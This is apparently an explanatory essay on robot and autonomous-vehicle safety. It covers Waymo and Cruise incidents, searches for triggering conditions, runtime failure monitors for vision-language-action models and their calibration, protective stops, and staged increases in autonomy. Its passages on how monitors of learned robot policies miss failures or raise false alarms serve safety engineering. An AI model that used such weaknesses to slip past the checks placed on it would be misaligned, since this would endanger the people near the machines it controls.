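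A robot arm that fails to grasp a cup may hurt nobody, and one that delivers the cup perfectly may still swing through the space where someone is leaning. LIBERO's simulated scenes contain no people. Kim and colleagues count robustness as evidence of safety only when it is explicitly linked to reducing a hazard, and a higher score on LIBERO-Plus has no such link. The tests do show that a model's movements can become wrong after a change that a person would hardly notice. Whether a wrong movement can hurt anyone depends on the arm's speed and force and on who can get within its reach.

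Simulated results also need checking on hardware, where motors lag, objects slip and cables get in the way. There is less evidence from physical robots, and it is more mixed. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trained a model to choose consistent movements from different camera angles, then tested it on a robot from angles it hadn't seen. On a task with a headphone stand, successes rose from 5 to 14 out of 30 attempts, so the robot still failed more than half the time. It closed a laptop lid, which needs less precision, in all 30 attempts.

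*Where Success Breaks* (2026) reports that physical robots stayed precise in unseen conditions after training that focused on cases close to failure. One task was fitting a plug with about 3 millimetres of clearance. The paper describes only selected examples of these trials, so they don't show how often the robots succeed. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested seven models on a physical arm, and one of them, ACT, succeeded in 18% of attempts in familiar conditions and 8% in unfamiliar ones. ACT's main problem was the tasks themselves, since it failed most attempts even in familiar conditions.

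### Waymo's recalls

Robotaxis are the best-documented cases outside the laboratory, because Waymo has to describe safety defects to NHTSA. Waymo has issued a series of recalls despite the low average crash rate discussed earlier. Because the company owns the vehicles, a recall usually means a software update. One recall in 2025 covered more than 1,200 vehicles after minor crashes with obstacles in the road, according to the Miami Herald.

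In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. Waymo's robotaxis already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 made this feature dangerous. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a robotaxi that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the robotaxi drove on.

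The report lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted 19 incidents, including one in which a robotaxi passed while a student was still in the road. The fleet had encountered stopped school buses before, so checking only whether the software had ever handled one would have found no gap. The combination of an old feature with new predictions was the unfamiliar condition.

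Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those robotaxis might not have had the new version yet, but that can't explain similar incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, which the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining. The cause has not been determined, but the update evidently did not end the problem.

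**Flooded roads.** On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove onto a flooded road, and the company then recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a vehicle on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that it couldn't cross, and slow down without stopping. The defect was therefore in how the vehicle responded to water it had already detected. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. In May it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its vehicles were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

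**Freeway construction zones.** Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events from spring 2026. In April, six robotaxi trips in Phoenix passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, but on 18 May seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given more weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

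Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and had updated all of them by 29 June. On 5 November, three of its robotaxis entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. California banned the company's driverless vehicles from state freeways on 11 November. Waymo then filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic, and was still developing the fix for closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

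Nobody was hurt in the school-bus, flood or construction-zone incidents, so they count as near misses, not late failures. The filings don't establish how often they happened per mile. The incidents are more useful as evidence about repairs, because all three problems returned after the first remedy, even though the company owns every vehicle, records what each one does and can update the whole fleet within weeks. A warehouse owner should not assume that a software patch has solved a problem until the robots have faced the same situation again in a test.

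### How to look for unfamiliar conditions before people are exposed

The main standard for this kind of search is ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles. It covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken but the system's intended behaviour was inadequate for the situation. Its central idea is the *triggering condition*, a circumstance that sets off a hazardous reaction. Engineers list the triggering conditions they can think of, make the vehicle safe in each, and then look for ones they have missed.

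The standard wasn't written for warehouses, but the owner can borrow the method. His list for the loading bay might begin like this:

| Triggering condition | Possible reaction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A worker kneels to free a strap | The robot approaches her as if she were a pallet | A kneeling dummy in several positions |
| A lorry's tail lift hangs above the scanner's beam | The robot drives its load into the lift | The lift at several heights |
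| Loose plastic wrap blows across the floor | The robot brakes hard and sheds its load | Wrap on a string, with nobody near |
| A lorry leaves and the dock edge is open | The robot drives over the edge | An open dock behind a temporary barrier |

The people who load the lorries should help write the list, because they know what goes wrong in the bay. The list will still contain only conditions that somebody thought of, and it will probably treat each one separately, although 20 conditions can combine into 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes and found that success was consistently lower than the separate results would predict. A robot that passes tests with a kneeling worker and with a raised tail lift may therefore still fail when both are present.

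**Deliberate perturbation** means changing a condition in small steps until the robot fails. This can be inexpensive. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) imitated a robot standing in the wrong place by moving the table, the objects and the camera 8 centimetres to the left and 6 centimetres forward, away from the arm. The tester should record how close the robot came to a dummy and how hard it hit the dummy, as well as whether it finished the task.

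VLA-REPLICA ran each model five times per task, which is reasonable for comparing models across many tasks but far too few for a safety decision. A robot that passes all five trials could still have a failure rate of 45%, by the same 95% standard as the rule of three. Perturbation tests also miss every condition that the tester didn't choose to change.

**Tests at the new site** can reveal conditions that nobody listed, such as a shortcut that the night shift takes through the bay, but they often miss rare ones. If a dangerous situation arises at random about once a month, a one-week trial has a 79% chance of missing it. A trial in June won't include January's ice, and workers may keep out of the robots' way if they know a test is running. Waymo tests on closed courses and then in phases on public roads before it expands, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard"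 warning* (Paoletto, 2026), but its vehicles still drove into construction zones.

**Operation without control authority**, often called shadow mode, runs new software on live sensor data while a person or the old software controls the machine. Engineers compare what the new software would have done with what happened. The new software's mistakes can't hurt anyone during the test, which can continue for months and so is more likely than a short trial to include rare conditions. This method suits a fault like the one with the school buses, because the records would show the software's command to drive on when a bus had its stop arm out.

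Someone has to review the disagreements found in shadow mode, and many will be harmless differences in style. If the old and new software share a blind spot, no disagreement will appear. Shadow mode also can't show how small errors grow, because the old software or the person keeps the machine on a familiar path and the new software never has to respond to the results of its own movements. The robots in the warehouse would still approach people at 1.5 metres per second, even when the new software's command was 2.0. The records could show whether the new software detected a kneeling worker, but not whether the robot would have stopped in time or how she would have reacted to a faster robot.

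## Detecting a loss of sensing and reaching a safe state

A robot driving through dust at 2.0 metres per second can't stop for a person its scanner detects only 2 metres away. The warehouse owner could still allow that speed in clear air if a system detects when the scanner's range shrinks and slows the robot in time. In some of the Tesla crashes, the alert came immediately before the impact, too late to help.

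### From a warning to a slower robot

The design work can follow five steps:

1. Name the assumption that has to hold. For the faster robots, it is that the scanner detects a standing person from at least 2.6 metres, the distance they need to stop. "The scanner works" would be too vague to check.
2. Choose a signal that changes when the assumption stops being true. The owner could bolt posts along the aisles at known positions and have each robot record how far away its scanner picks them up. The posts should be dull and dark, because a shiny one would stay visible long after a worker in dark overalls had disappeared.
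3. Set a threshold with some margin, such as 3.0 metres.
4. State the response and its deadline. The robot must start to slow before its range falls below 2.6 metres, and must be down to 1.7 metres per second by the time the range is 2 metres.
5. Test the whole chain, from the dust to the wheels.

The deadline depends on how fast the dust arrives. If a cloud cuts the range from 4 metres to 2 over ten seconds, the range takes two seconds to fall from 3.0 to 2.6 metres, which is enough time for a decent monitor. If a gust does the same in one second, the robot has only 0.2 seconds, less than its reaction time of 0.3 seconds, so no threshold near 3.0 metres would help. In the loading bay, where an opening door can let in a gust, the owner would have to set a low speed limit that applies even when the air is clear.

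The owner should stir up dust in a closed aisle, with the robot fully loaded, and time how long it takes to reach the lower speed. Testing only the monitor would miss delays caused by a slow radio link or by a heavy pallet that lengthens braking. If the robot meets the deadline in 59 out of 59 trials, the owner can conclude with 95% confidence that it misses the deadline less than 5% of the time under those conditions.

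### Signals a monitor can use

**Self-checks** are the cheapest way to detect a loss of sensing. For example, a safety-rated laser scanner measures the dirt on its window and switches the robot off when there is too much. Self-checks also detect a failed laser or missing data. They can't detect that someone has knocked the mount sideways, because the scanner still works but points the wrong way.

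**Disagreement between sensors** reveals that a mount has been knocked out of position, because the scanner and the camera then put the same wall in different places. The method fails when one cause affects both sensors in the same way. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that duplicate components may share software, communication, calibration or a power supply.

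**Detectors of unusual input** compare current data with data from normal operation, so they need no examples of failure. They raise alarms about harmless changes such as new paint, and can miss danger that looks ordinary, such as an empty scan. Their performance varies a lot between sets of tasks. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple novelty score with several trained monitors on simulated robot-arm tasks. The novelty score was the best of the main methods at telling failing runs from successful ones on one set of tasks, but among the worst on another.

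**Predictors of task failure** estimate whether the robot is about to fail at its task. Most learn from recordings of successful and failed runs. Agia developed one that doesn't need examples of failure. It checks whether successive plans contradict each other and whether the task has stopped progressing. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested the contradiction check alone on one simulated robot. The check caught 94% of the failures, but the paper's figures imply that it also raised an alarm in 78% of the successful runs. Agia's full system adds the progress check, which might have caught other failures but couldn't have removed those false alarms.

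For the warehouse, I would start with the scanner's self-check and the posts, because both relate directly to how far away a robot can detect a person. A predictor of task failure might warn that a pallet is about to slip, but it isn't designed to warn that a person is in the way.

### The price of each alarm

Suppose the monitor makes one check in each robot-hour. It raises an alarm in 95% of dusty hours, and by mistake in 1% of clear ones. The first year had 4,000 dusty hours and 196,000 clear hours, which gives:

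| | Dusty hours | Clear hours |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 3,800 | 1,960 |
| No alarm | 200 | 194,040 |

About a third of the 5,760 alarms are false, even though the monitor is wrong in only 1% of clear hours, because clear hours far outnumber dusty ones. The fleet would have about 16 alarms a day, five of them false. It would also spend 200 hours a year in dust without any warning.

How much a false alarm disrupts work depends on how the robot responds. If the robot slows from 2.0 to 1.5 metres per second for the rest of the hour, the 1,960 false alarms reduce the distance the fleet can drive by about 0.25%. If each one stops the robot until someone has spent ten minutes checking it, they take 327 hours of staff time, and people will soon be tempted to clear alarms without looking. A mild automatic response therefore lets the owner use a more sensitive monitor. A setting that caught 99% of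 dusty hours and gave false alarms in 5% of clear ones would miss only 40 dusty hours. It would also produce 9,800 false alarms, which would be tolerable if each one only slowed a robot down.

In the loading bay, the same monitor would look more accurate but protect people less well. If the whole fleet worked there, it would have 60,000 dusty hours a year. Only 2% of the alarms would be false, but the monitor would miss 3,000 dusty hours instead of 200.

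A real monitor checks many times a second, so "1% false alarms" means little unless the supplier states whether the rate is per check or per hour. Even at one check per second, a 1% error rate per check would produce 36 false alarms an hour. To keep the chance of a false alarm to 1% per hour, the monitor could be wrong on only about one in 360,000 clear checks, if its errors were independent.

**When the monitor uses the failing sensor.** Suppose the scanner misses a person in 10% of dusty encounters, and the monitor misses the dust in 5%. If the misses are independent, both happen in 0.5% of dusty encounters.

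The scanner's and monitor's failures are unlikely to be independent if the monitor reads the same scanner. Thin dust produces stray echoes that are easy to notice, but thick dust can leave the scan nearly empty, and the monitor may then also classify the scan as an empty aisle. In the worst case, the monitor fails only in encounters where the scanner has also missed the person, and both fail in 50 encounters out of 1,000. A test that measured only the monitor's detection rate would give 95% whether or not the failures were independent.

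The posts reduce this problem because a missing echo from a post is evidence of a fault. A dust meter on the wall would be better because it works independently of the scanner.

### Conformal calibration

Researchers who build these monitors usually set the threshold by *conformal calibration*, which uses held-out runs to limit how often the alarm sounds by mistake. The monitor gives every moment of a run a risk score. An engineer takes *N* successful runs that played no part in training, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these from lowest to highest. If the engineer will accept false alarms in a fraction α of successful runs, the threshold is the score in position

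$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α at 5%, *k* is 95. A new successful run of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the enlarged ranking, so it has a 5% chance of scoring above the 95th. The argument works however the scores are distributed and however poor the monitor is. It does need enough runs: at least 9 for a 10% limit and 99 for a 1% limit.

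The guarantee depends on the new run being interchangeable with the old ones. If the engineer calibrates in clear air and the robot then works in dust, the new scores come from a different population, and 5% is no longer a guaranteed limit. Dust might raise the scores of successful runs and set off constant false alarms. It might also make scans look emptier and lower the scores, so that dangerous runs stay under the threshold. An overall rate of 5% can also hide a much higher rate in dust.

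Even when conditions don't change, this guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. An engineer can limit missed failures in the same way by calibrating on failed runs, but the owner of a robot that has never hurt anyone would have to stage those runs with a dummy.

Liu and colleagues describe two more ways a robot can raise more false alarms than intended. Many monitors use a threshold that changes as a task proceeds. If an engineer sets the threshold separately for each moment, allowing a 5% false alarm rate each time, a run with hundreds of moments has many chances to cross it, so far more than 5% of successful runs can end in an alarm. Similarly, if a robot has two monitors and acts on an alarm from either, the limit on its overall false alarm rate is the sum of the two monitors' limits.

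### Three monitors tested in 2026

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) addresses the calibration problem by building on SAFE, an earlier monitor that estimates the risk of failure from the internal activity of a vision-language-action model. The team added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions, both when training the monitor and when setting its threshold. They tested it in simulation and on a Franka robot arm doing pick-and-place tasks with new objects, clutter and changed lighting.

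They report an F1 score, which combines the share of failures the monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are right; 1 is perfect. On the physical arm, controlled by the model π0, SAFE scored 0.41 and SAFECAST 0.54, averaged over a range of alarm settings. With the related model π0-FAST, SAFE scored 0.75 and SAFECAST 0.81. The gains in simulation were smaller, from 0.71 to 0.75 for π0 and from 0.86 to 0.87 for OpenVLA.

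Always predicting failure would have given an F1 of 0.73 on the physical π0 runs, because more than half of them failed. A constant alarm is useless, but the comparison suggests that SAFECAST missed many failures there. When the researchers set it to give few false alarms, its F1 was only 0.30. A buyer would also need to know the false alarm rate and the warning time, which F1 does not show. Adding still more kinds of variation to the training and calibration runs, such as changed lighting and table textures, generally made the monitor worse.

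**ReAP** combines two alarms. One uses camera images to check whether the robot is already failing. The other predicts the result of the robot's next planned movement and checks it before the robot moves. Liu and colleagues tested ReAP on two simulated robots, with 150 runs each. The table gives averages over five alarm settings. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published figures. The warning times compare the alarm with another AI model's estimate of when the run began to go wrong.

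| Robot model | Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 81% | 27% | 8% of the run before |
| OpenVLA | SAFE-MLP | 49% | 12% | 5% after |
| OpenVLA | FIPER | 68% | 7% | 49% after |
| π0 | ReAP | 78% | 5% | 5% before |
| π0 | SAFE-MLP | 84% | 11% | 2% after |
| π0 | FIPER | 85% | 12% | 18% after |
| π0 | Diff-DAgger | 99% | 93% | 12% before |

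SAFE-MLP is a version of SAFE, FIPER checks for unusual images and uncertain actions, and Diff-DAgger measures only uncertainty. Diff-DAgger catches nearly every failure because it almost always raises an alarm. ReAP best balances catching failures with warning early, but it still misses about a fifth of failures. On OpenVLA, it warns an average of roughly two seconds ahead at the simulator's usual speed, counting only the failures it catches.

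ReAP monitored 40 test runs each of folding cloth, stacking plates and picking up cubes on a physical two-armed robot. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on failed runs and its accuracy on successful runs, was 71% for the cloth, 90% for the plates and 80% for the cubes. Guessing would give 50%. No other monitor scored higher on any of these tasks, though FIPER matched ReAP on the cubes. In simulation, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 77% on tasks from its training and 68% on new ones, even though Liu and colleagues had reset its thresholds using runs of the new tasks.

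**Streaming Failure Forecasting** keeps training a failure monitor after the robot is deployed. After each run, it uses the outcome to adjust the last layer of the monitor's network. It moves the alarm threshold only after successful runs, because an alarm can be false only in those runs. Jadhav and colleagues tested it on 434 recorded runs of physical SO-101 arms controlled by four models, in which the task or the model version changed without notice. They measured how often the monitor scored a failing run higher than a successful run of the same task, where 50% is chance. After a change, the rate was 54% for a monitor that had stopped learning and 66% for the one that kept learning.

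In the first ten runs after a change, the learning monitor performed the same as the fixed one, so it would have given someone standing near the robot no extra protection. The gap was wide only in runs 21 to 30, at 71% against 51%. When nothing had changed, the learning monitor was slightly worse than the fixed one.

In simulation, false alarms stayed between 8% and 9% of successful runs, close to the 10% target. When lighting and objects changed together, they rose to between 19% and 37%. On one set of long tasks, the learning monitor raised an early alarm in 48% of failing runs, compared with 39% for the fixed one. An early alarm is one raised before the quickest successful run would have finished, so it may still come after the robot has dropped an object. The false-alarm rate can't be reliably estimated from the physical runs, because five calibration runs were too few to set a 10% threshold.

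Training a monitor on the outcomes of runs is awkward around people, because the failures it learns from might be injuries. And if an alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether the run would have failed. Jadhav and colleagues avoided this by replaying recordings, and in the ReAP tests the alarms didn't affect the robot's behavior. So we can't tell from either experiment whether a warning would have led to a safe state in time. Both also judged a run by whether the robot finished its task, not by whether it endangered anyone. I would use such monitors to slow a robot down or call for help, but not as the only protection for people near a moving arm.

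### Protective stops

Industrial practice keeps that last line of protection separate from the software that does the robot's work. The main standard is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the installation around it. The revision spells out the safety functions and how reliable each must be, adds cybersecurity requirements, and incorporates rules on human-robot contact that used to be in a separate document. The standard applies to industrial arms. Driverless trucks, such as the warehouse robots, fall under ISO 3691-4.

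A *protective stop* happens automatically, for instance when a person crosses a light beam, whereas an emergency stop needs someone to press a button. An electrical standard, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three ways of stopping:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once and lets the brakes do the rest.
- Category 1 brakes under control and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brakes under control and keeps the power on, so a safety circuit has to check that the machine really stays still.

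"Safety-rated" means that the parts performing the stop meet a stated level of reliability. A common requirement is *performance level d*, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, or less than one every five years across the warehouse fleet. Systems that meet it typically have two channels that check each other, so that a single fault doesn't disable the stop. A learned monitor that misses 200 dusty hours in a year falls far short of this requirement, so it may request a stop but should not be able to cancel one.

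Performance levels cover only equipment faults, so they don't account for a working scanner that can't see through a dust cloud. The owner therefore still needs the slower speed in the bay, or a fence, even if every component on the robot is certified.

### When stopping is dangerous

A protective stop works because most industrial machines are harmless once they stand still. But *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with something may cause harm by stopping immediately. For example, a surgical instrument could freeze while gripping tissue, or a car could halt in a fast lane in fog. The survey recommends moving to whatever state carries the least risk in the current task. To choose that state, the robot has to understand what has just happened, and it may have misunderstood.

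**The Cruise accident.** On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped. The driver of the other car fled.

Another driver started what was already a terrible accident, and the taxi made it worse by moving. Its software classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond to that kind of crash by pulling over to clear the road. It drove off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the data for an inquiry Cruise commissioned, found that a camera on the car's left side had shown her legs the whole time. The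 software briefly detected them but never identified or tracked her.

San Francisco officials had complained for months about stalled robotaxis that blocked traffic and emergency vehicles, so Cruise had good reason to make its cars pull over after a minor collision. Its mistake was letting the car move before it had accounted for the person it had just hit. A safer rule would treat anyone who disappears from view next to the car as still there. The car would occasionally block a lane as a result, but that is much less harmful than dragging someone.

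Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars so that they would stay put after such a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar accident with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet could easily drive for years without meeting that situation, so a clean record would not have exposed the fault. (Cruise's record was not clean, since its cars had already been in crashes with injuries, so this is not a textbook late failure.)

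Cruise representatives met regulators the next day, including NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles. By then more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which led the inquiry. The representatives planned to show a video of the whole event without describing it. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

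The Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the second movement from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not conclude that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. In 2024, however, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

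The omitted fact was the most useful one about the accident. A regulator who heard only about the first impact would have looked at how fast the taxi braked and might well have let the other 949 cars keep using the same pull-over rule.

### Humanoids without power

An ordinary industrial arm has brakes that hold it in place when the power goes off. A humanoid on two legs stays upright only because its motors correct its balance many times a second, so a category 0 stop can make it fall. Suppose it is 1.7 metres tall, leans forward by 5 degrees when the power goes and topples like a rigid pole. It hits the floor a little over a second later, and its head lands at a speed of about

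$$v = \sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.8 \times 1.7} \approx 7 \text{ m/s}$$

That is 25 kilometres per hour, for a machine that weighs perhaps 65 kilograms. A real robot would probably crumple at the knees and reach less far, but it isn't safe to assume so. An emergency stop would be harmless for the humanoid that thrashed while hanging from a stand, but if the robot were standing free, the stop could injure the person who pressed the button.

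A better response is a form of category 1 stop, in which the robot puts down its load, sits or kneels, and only then loses power. A person may keep walking towards it during this time. If sitting takes two seconds and she approaches at 1.6 metres per second, a common design figure for walking speed, she covers 3.2 metres. The robot could fall on her if she is within 1.7 metres, so a sensor must detect her from almost 5 metres away. A controlled descent also needs working sensors and a working balance program. If those have failed, the robot will fall whatever the response, and only distance or a barrier protects people.

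Existing industrial standards largely assume that a machine stays put when it loses power. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that work on adapting the main safety standards lagged behind the technology. ISO has begun to fill the gap with ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, whether on legs or wheels. In 2025 it was still a working draft, an early stage at which requirements can change completely, and ISO standards often take about three years to write. Before relying on it, a buyer should check what stage it has reached and treat any claim that a humanoid "complies" with a draft as a statement of intent. Until ISO publishes the standard, the buyer has to ask the maker what the robot does when someone presses the stop button, then watch a test with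 the robot fully loaded and nobody within reach.

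## Raising a robot's autonomy in controlled steps

Once a robot can slow down and stop reliably, its owner will want it to do more. Each extra freedom may be reasonable by itself, but the risk builds up when people approve several in turn and compare each only with the previous setup.

### Six ways to give a robot more freedom

Tesla's robotaxi service provides documented examples of four ways in which autonomy rises:

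- A wider area. Tesla is extending the service in Austin to the suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park, according to Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.
- Higher speed. Tesla planned to move onto faster roads in late 2026, while also adding hours and more kinds of weather, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026).
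- Fewer supervisors. On 22 January 2026 Tesla began removing the employees who rode along as safety monitors. Uber had earlier cut its test crews from two operators to one.
- Longer unattended runs. The Austin service used to stop at 11 p.m. and now runs all night, as Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, describes.

The other two are removing a barrier and installing new software that lets the robot decide more for itself. For example, a factory might take down the fence around a robot arm after a year without incidents, or an update might let a delivery robot choose its own route instead of following a painted line.

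Tesla announced its changes, and most were too large to count as autonomy creep. People seldom document steps they consider too small to review, so the next example of creep is invented.

### Four approvals and a collision

Suppose four people each approve one change to the warehouse robots over two years. The operations manager raises the speed from 1.5 to 2.0 metres per second. A shift leader allows heavier pallets, which reduces braking from 1 to 0.8 m/s². A technician installs a dust filter that adds 0.3 seconds to the reaction time. A maintenance planner postpones replacing the scanners, and their range in clear air falls from 4 to 3.5 metres.

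The table shows how far from a standing person the robot would stop in clear air.

| Change | If it were the only change | With all the changes so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 m | 2.4 m |
| Higher speed | 1.4 m | 1.4 m |
| Gentler braking | 2.1 m | 0.9 m |
| Slower reaction | 2.0 m | 0.3 m |
| Shorter range | 1.9 m | Hits the person at about 0.6 m/s |

Each change is safe by itself, with at least 1.4 metres to spare, but together they make the robot hit someone standing in plain view. All four people used part of the same safety margin, and none of them had a reason to calculate how much they had used in total.

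The same thing can happen when nobody can measure the margin. Five approvals that each raise the risk by a fifth may all look tolerable, but together they raise it to about 2.5 times its starting level. So a reviewer should compare each proposal with the last review of the whole system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists changes that can undermine an earlier safety claim without any visible failure, including firmware updates, recalibrated sensors, new payloads and new users.

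### A procedure for each step

1. Describe the change exactly, along with everything else that has changed since the last full review. The survey considers a label such as "indoor operation" too broad, because it leaves out payloads, tools, supervision and how close people come. "Up to 2.0 metres per second in the aisles, when the scanner's range is at least 3 metres" is specific enough to check.
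2. Mark which old evidence no longer applies. A minor change may need only a few targeted tests. The survey advises that a change to the robot's physical authority, its core behaviour or people's exposure to hazards may require a fresh evaluation of the whole system.
3. Cap the exposure by limiting the number of robots, the hours and the area. Permission should lapse when the robots reach the cap, so that somebody has to renew it deliberately.
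4. Choose warning measures, such as near misses and protective stops, and record them under the old arrangement first. Otherwise there will be nothing to compare the new numbers with.
5. Fix in advance what will halt the step. Name a person who can halt it without asking anyone whose targets depend on it.
6. Keep a way back. That means keeping the old software, the fence and enough trained staff until the step has ended.

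A way to return a robot to less autonomy is easy to neglect because it costs money and seems useless while all goes well. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, has no steering wheel or pedals, so if Tesla had to put a human monitor back into one, that person couldn't steer it.

### Changing the speed and the site separately

The warehouse owner has two speeds and two sites, which makes four combinations. He has experience with only one of them.

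| | 1.5 m/s or slower | 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Aisles | 200,000 hours without injury | No experience; the robot must slow down in dust |
| Loading bay | No experience; dust in 30% of hours | No experience; the robot can't stop in time in dust |

If he introduced dust and the higher speed at the same time and near misses went up, he wouldn't know which change to reverse. Introducing them separately avoids this problem, but passing both steps doesn't justify running at the higher speed in dust, because the robot hits a standing person only under those combined conditions.

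**Speed in the aisles.** The owner could start in the aisles, because the layout and the people are familiar. He lets ten robots drive at 2.0 metres per second in clear air and has them slow down whenever their sensing range shrinks. Three months of this gives 10,000 robot-hours. The dispatch software must keep these ten robots out of the loading bay, because sending them there on a busy evening would create the fourth combination by accident.

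The cap limits the harm if he has misjudged the risk. Suppose the new speed causes 15 injuries per 100,000 hours, ten times the highest rate consistent with the first year's record. The ten robots would injure one or two people in three months, while the whole fleet would injure 30 in a year.

Three months without an injury would prove little about the injury rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one injury per 100,000 hours takes 300,000 injury-free hours. That is 18 months for the whole fleet, or seven and a half years for ten robots. If one injury happened during that time, the requirement would rise to about 474,000 hours, or 28 months for the fleet. Few owners will wait that long before each step, so they have to decide mainly on tests and on measures that reveal a change in risk sooner than injury counts do.

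The loading bay step should begin with the bay closed and a dummy in place of a person. When people come back, the robots should drive more slowly than in the aisles. At 0.9 metres per second, a robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop and covers about 0.7 metres. A worker walking towards it at 1 metre per second covers 1.2 metres in that time, so together they cover about 1.9 metres. The scanner detects a person in dust at 2 metres, so the robot has stopped by the time she reaches it.

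That is much slower than the owner wanted. He could raise the limit if tests in the bay showed that the scanner detects people from farther away than he had assumed. He would need a sensor that works in dust, or a fence, before running the robot at the higher speed.

### Near misses as an early warning

The owner needs a definition of a near miss that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as any occasion when a robot moving faster than 0.5 metres per second comes within half a metre of a person. Suppose the first year's logs contain 400 of these, or two per 1,000 hours. At that rate, the ten faster robots would have about 20 in their 10,000 hours.

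He could plan to halt the step if the count reaches 30. This gives him about a 2% chance of halting unnecessarily if the true rate hasn't changed, and a 96% chance of halting within the three months if it has doubled. Injuries are far too rare for him to detect a doubling that quickly by counting them.

It's much less certain what a doubling of near misses means for injuries. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers still use these ratios, known as Heinrich's triangle, but they vary widely between kinds of work, and events that rarely hurt anyone can have different causes from those that kill. The owner's own data don't help much either. By the rule of three, 400 near misses without an injury are consistent with a rate as high as one injury per 133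 near misses, and the true rate could be a hundred times lower.

Even if he established a ratio, it might not hold at a higher speed. A robot moving at 2.0 metres per second carries 78% more kinetic energy than at 1.5, so the same number of close encounters could lead to worse injuries. Near misses can also fall while the danger in dust stays the same, for example if he repaints the crossings and people stop cutting corners in clear air.

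The most serious weakness is that a robot can't record a person it hasn't detected. Suppose people step in front of the robots 100 times in clear air and 100 times in dust. The scanners detect 95 of them in clear air and 80 in dust, and the robots log a protective stop for each detection. Logged stops fall by about a sixth, which looks like progress, but the number of undetected people rises from 5 to 20.

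The owner therefore needs a count of close encounters that doesn't rely on the scanner, for example from radio tags in the workers' vests. If a tag registers even one close encounter that is missing from the robot's log, the step should halt immediately.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording other events, including unexpected stops, repeated retries, human corrections and "unsafe successes", in which the robot completes its task but endangers someone. It also warns that a lack of recorded harm may be due to cautious operators or incomplete reporting.

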